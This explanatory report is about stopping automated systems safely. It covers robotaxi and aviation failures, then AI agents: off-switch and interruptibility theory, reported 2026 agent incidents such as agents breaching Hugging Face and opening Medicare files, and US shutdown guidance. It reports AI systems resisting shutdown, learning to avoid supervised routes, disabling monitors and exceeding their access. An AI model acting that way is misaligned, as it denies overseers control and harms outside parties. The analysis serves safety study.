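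During the blackout, several Waymo cars stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Torres, 2025). A city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025). Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it was suspending service, and its cars were back on the road on Sunday afternoon (Mission Local, 2025).

Even a modest overload can produce long waits. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. They keep up easily with 30 requests a minute. If a blackout raises the rate to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, even though the assistants work as fast as before. After 10 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes for an answer.

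Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so freeing one might first require moving another. This is hard to arrange if assistants treat each car as a separate case.

Waiting was a reasonable fallback for a single uncertain car but a poor one for a fleet. Shutting down the service also took time, because each car still needed somewhere to go. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive, and later began a software update to give them more information about regional power cuts. The update could reduce the number of requests for help that cars make, which may work better than hiring enough assistants for a rare emergency.

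A blackout is also a fairly mild test compared with an earthquake, which could block the roads to the depots and cut the cars' connection to their assistants. The safety researcher Philip Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

### Patterns across the cases

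| Case | Initial problem | Practices that failed | Time available | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Old code on one of eight servers | Testing, monitoring, shutdown | About 45 minutes | Loss of over $460 million |
| Tempe | Wrong prediction of a pedestrian's path | Testing, monitoring of the driver, fallback, handback | 5.6 seconds from detection | One death |
| Boeing 737 MAX | False reading from one sensor | Testing, handback, grounding | Minutes, with a response assumed within 3 seconds | 346 deaths in two crashes |
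| Cruise | Misread collision | Fallback and its testing | About 7 seconds after the first stop | Pedestrian dragged 20 feet |
| San Francisco blackout | Dark traffic signals | Fallback, remote assistance | Hours | Blocked streets |

Which state is safe depends on the situation. Cruise's taxi should have stayed where it was, while Waymo's waiting cars should have moved out of the way. Either response, written into the software as a fixed rule, would have been wrong in one of these cases. The software needs reliable information to choose between them, but a fallback often begins because its information is unreliable.

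One option is to choose the response that does the least harm if the software is wrong. After contact with an unidentified object, a car could stay still until a person has looked underneath it. This would sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump, but such contacts are rare enough for the delay to be acceptable. Waiting is harder to justify when traffic lights lose power, because hundreds of cars may be unable to determine whether to proceed at the same time, and each one that waits makes it harder for the others to get through.

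Shared causes are easy to miss when a company studies one vehicle at a time. If each of 300 taxis has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling in any given hour, the company should expect a stalled car about once every three hours and almost never ten in the same hour. But a power cut can stall ten within minutes because it affects them all. Software faults are also shared. Every 737 MAX had the same MCAS design, and Knight's technicians spread a fault from one server to eight. A company therefore has to test the whole fleet's response to one event, for example by sending simulated requests from hundreds of cars to its real control room.

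Such an event also makes human help scarce. A company with plenty of staff for an average day may have far too few in the worst hour, and the police and fire crews who might move a stalled car are busy too. Companies can prepare by giving each car a fallback that works without a human response, and by withdrawing part of the fleet before the backlog grows.

Three of the organisations had warnings before the worst harm occurred. Knight had its e-mails and its loss in 2011, Lion Air had the faults on earlier flights, and Uber had drivers who used their phones. Someone received each warning, but no rule required the system to stop until somebody had dealt with it.

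Accident reports cannot show how often these safeguards worked. The NTSB described one death after Uber's software suppressed braking, but not how many needless emergency stops the suppression had prevented. That number matters because needless stops can cause rear-end collisions, and other vehicles had hit Uber's self-driving test cars from behind 25 times in the previous 18 months. Waymo gave a rare count of successes, its 7,000 crossings, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without the number of cars that stalled.

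A fallback that works 999 times in 1,000 and one that works half the time could produce identical accident reports. To tell them apart, investigators would need the company to record and share every alarm, handback and automatic stop, including those that ended well.

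## Stopping AI agents that act through software

Each system in the accident cases did one job, such as driving a car or routing orders. A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do many kinds of tasks, from writing code to ordering supplies. If an operator connects an agent to industrial equipment, it can endanger people as directly as a faulty pump controller can.

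An agent with a web browser has no fixed operating domain, because nobody can list every website and file it might come across. A driverless taxi company can list the streets, speeds and weather conditions its cars will drive in, but an agent's operator can only define what the agent may access and do, and then has to make sure those limits hold.

Agents also act faster than people can review their actions. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), the security researcher Florian Roth points out that an alert can arrive within seconds, while the decision to take a system offline can take an hour. He was discussing attackers' agents, but an operator whose own agent misbehaves faces the same delay. An agent that acts every two seconds would take 1,800 actions in that hour, but only five if it were stopped automatically after 10 seconds.

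An agent may affect people who have no connection to its operator. Unlike a pedestrian who can see a taxi coming, an organisation may not know that an agent has entered its systems, or whom to call about it.

Ending one process may not stop an agent's activity, because the agent may have started other agents, scheduled a job for the next day or sent an order to a supplier. Similarly, participants at a NIST workshop said that isolating a single computer may not contain an agent with access to many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The AI Agent Index found that some commercial agents have no documented way to stop them.

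The safe state is also less obvious for a software agent than for a car, which can park out of traffic. If an agent is moving a hospital's appointments from one database to another, stopping it halfway could leave both incomplete. Runtime assurance is hard to apply too, because no backup controller can undo a payment or the disclosure of a medical file.

### Learning from interruptions

An off switch is useful only if the system does not interfere with it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites Stephen Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to resist shutdown, because the system cannot achieve the goal while it is off. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Some commentators have argued instead that an AI system would have no reason to resist unless someone programmed it to preserve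 itself.

A system that learns by trial and error could also come to avoid interruptions without any plan to survive. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, call an agent safely interruptible if it does not learn to prevent interruptions or to seek them. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it updates its estimate of an action's value. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, use these targets:

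- Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Here r is the immediate reward and γ is the weight given to later rewards.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for a delivery through a supervised corridor and 8 for a delivery by a longer route that nobody watches. On half of the corridor trips, an operator stops the robot and sends it back, so it earns nothing. With γ set to 1, Sarsa estimates the corridor's value at 5, the average reward for those trips, so the robot learns to take the longer route, where nobody can stop it. Q-learning estimates the corridor's value at 10 because it uses the value of the best next action, which is still to finish the delivery, even when the operator steps in. A robot trained this way therefore keeps using the corridor.

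Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs only a simple change. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* explains the general idea roughly as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received the reward it expected. In the example, the robot would record 10 points for each interrupted trip instead of none.

The drawback is that the robot doesn't learn why the operator stopped it. If there were people in the corridor, it will drive towards them again next time, and the operator will have to stop it again. The proof also covers only what an agent learns from interruptions, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that an agent who already knows what an off switch does will plan around it.

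### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat an interruption as information about what the person wants. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to maximise the benefit to the person, but it is uncertain how much the action would benefit them.

For example, an agent is considering deleting some old files. It estimates a 60% chance that they are unused, in which case deleting them is worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that someone needs them, in which case deleting them is worth −10 points.

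| Agent's choice | Files unused (60%) | Files needed (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Ask someone who always decides correctly | +10 | 0 | +6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is best because the person blocks the deletion only when it would do harm. The incentive to ask is the average value of asking minus the average value of the better of the other two choices, here 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, this incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

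The result depends on the person's decisions being related to the benefit. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the best of the other choices. If the reviewer approves everything, the average benefit from asking is 2, the same as from deleting at once, and any delay makes asking worse. Even with a perfect reviewer, the agent in the example should not wait if the delay would reduce the benefit by more than 4 points, which could matter for an agent that works much faster than its reviewer.

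Human error weakens the incentive too. Let p be the agent's estimated chance that the files are unused, and e the chance that the reviewer makes the wrong decision in either case. Deleting at once is worth 20p − 10 on average, and asking is worth 10p − 10e. If p is at least one half, asking is better only when

e < 1 − p.

The agent should ask a reviewer only if the reviewer is wrong less often than the agent estimates it would be by itself. An agent that is 60% confident should ask any reviewer who is wrong less than 40% of the time, while one that is 95% confident should ask only if the reviewer is wrong less than 5% of the time.

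An agent that is certain that deleting the files is worth 10 has no incentive to ask a reviewer first. Asking a perfect reviewer is also worth 10, but asking one who errs 1% of the time is worth only 9.9, so the agent does better not to ask. This is true whether or not its certainty is justified. An agent that is confidently wrong therefore has the least incentive to defer, although a working off switch is most important for that agent.

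An agent is sometimes right to ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child turn it off. But an agent could apply the same reasoning to a competent adult whom it wrongly considers unreliable.

Alarm fatigue suggests that people make mistakes even when lives are at stake, but the original analysis of human error assumes that they make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the theory to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

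People may also know less than the agent, a situation that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies. Suppose the agent has checked that the files are unused, but the reviewer cannot check and reasonably believes that someone probably needs them. The reviewer would refuse, so asking is worth 0 and deleting without asking is worth 10. The agent then has no incentive to defer, even though the reviewer reasoned correctly. Giving the reviewer the agent's evidence would restore agreement if the reviewer had time to read it and could trust it.

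The game is more useful for identifying what deference depends on than for predicting how today's agents behave. Developers train language models on text and rewards, and cannot simply give them the goal of maximising a person's benefit or choose how uncertain they are. In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

### How long two incidents went unnoticed

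Even a fully cooperative agent keeps running until someone notices that it needs to be stopped. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how long that can take.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. By then the attack had been over for a week, so a shutdown could only prevent further harm. Stopping any one agent during the attack would have made little difference. About 700 of the evaluation's roughly 1,200 agents took part, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

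The delay was much longer in Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August, 44 to 74 days later, and took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. By then it was 10 September, 84 days after the files were opened. Faster detection would have saved more time, but prompt notification also matters because an agency cannot warn the people affected or look for further damage until it knows what happened.

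TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives the same figure of 84 days. It also reports that a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Four companies disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The author counts more than 80, though Mitiga may profit from concern about such incidents.

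These delays probably understate the problem because they exclude incidents that nobody has noticed. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. That is an opinion rather than a count, but companies that took weeks to find the known incidents cannot easily rule it out.

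### What US agencies asked for in October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. The definition extends beyond computer security to unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised control of physical equipment, which could endanger health or the environment. The document also covers near misses.

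Operators should define each agent's intended boundaries and scope of action, which gives it something closer to an operating domain. They should also decide in advance when to shut it down. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, these shutdown policies should cover unintended activity, failures of the agent's controls, and monitors that stop working or have been tampered with.

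It is important that the rule covers monitor failure, because a broken monitor and a working one with nothing to report are both silent. If agents keep running during an outage, nobody can tell whether they are staying within their limits. The rule also prevents an agent from gaining unsupervised time by disabling its monitor. A training run may lose little time under the rule, since a monitor that is unavailable 0.1% of the time would halt it for about nine hours a year. An agent that helps run a waterworks would need a backup before its operator adopted the same rule.

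The agencies want companies to stop agents quickly and take their time restarting them. National Law Review reports that the practices call for automatically shutting down the affected activity and pausing similar agents, which addresses the problem of copies. Before agents resume, the operator should check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work and that the strengthened safeguards would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Senior leaders should allow a restart only if they find the remaining risk acceptable, and the company should record that risk.

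A few successful replays are weak evidence, because an agent may behave differently each time. Replays also test only the incident that already happened.

The document also asks companies to recover from an incident during training without reinforcing the behaviour that caused it or making future misbehaviour harder to detect. Orseau and Armstrong were similarly concerned that an agent might learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. Their proofs cover only particular learning methods, so a company training a large language model has to test whether its own recovery procedure works.

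Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their agents during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same problems the agent misses.

The TechRadar piece objects that the guidance is written for AI developers and neglects the organisations their agents harm. The practices include notifying affected parties, but they give little help to an agency that has never used an AI agent and has to work out what one did in its systems. The definition of a control incident also leaves out actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking. Treating these actions separately helps engineers find the cause, but a patient whose records leak suffers the same harm in either case.

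The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

### What NIST plans next

On 2 November, NIST published IR 8621, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises the views of more than 400 participants at a workshop in May. Participants warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk.

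The main plan is to update SP 800-61, NIST's guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that cause harm. Part B is less certain than Part A, but it is closer to NIST's definition of safety because a system can give a dangerous instruction without being hacked.

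NIST also plans to examine how organisations should keep records of what AI systems do and share information about incidents. Investigators need records of an agent's instructions, outputs and actions, but these can contain private information. A supplier may also hold the records an affected organisation needs, so participants wanted contracts to settle access and notification in advance. NIST intends to set up a community of organisations to exchange lessons and hold exercises, but has set no deadlines for any of this work.
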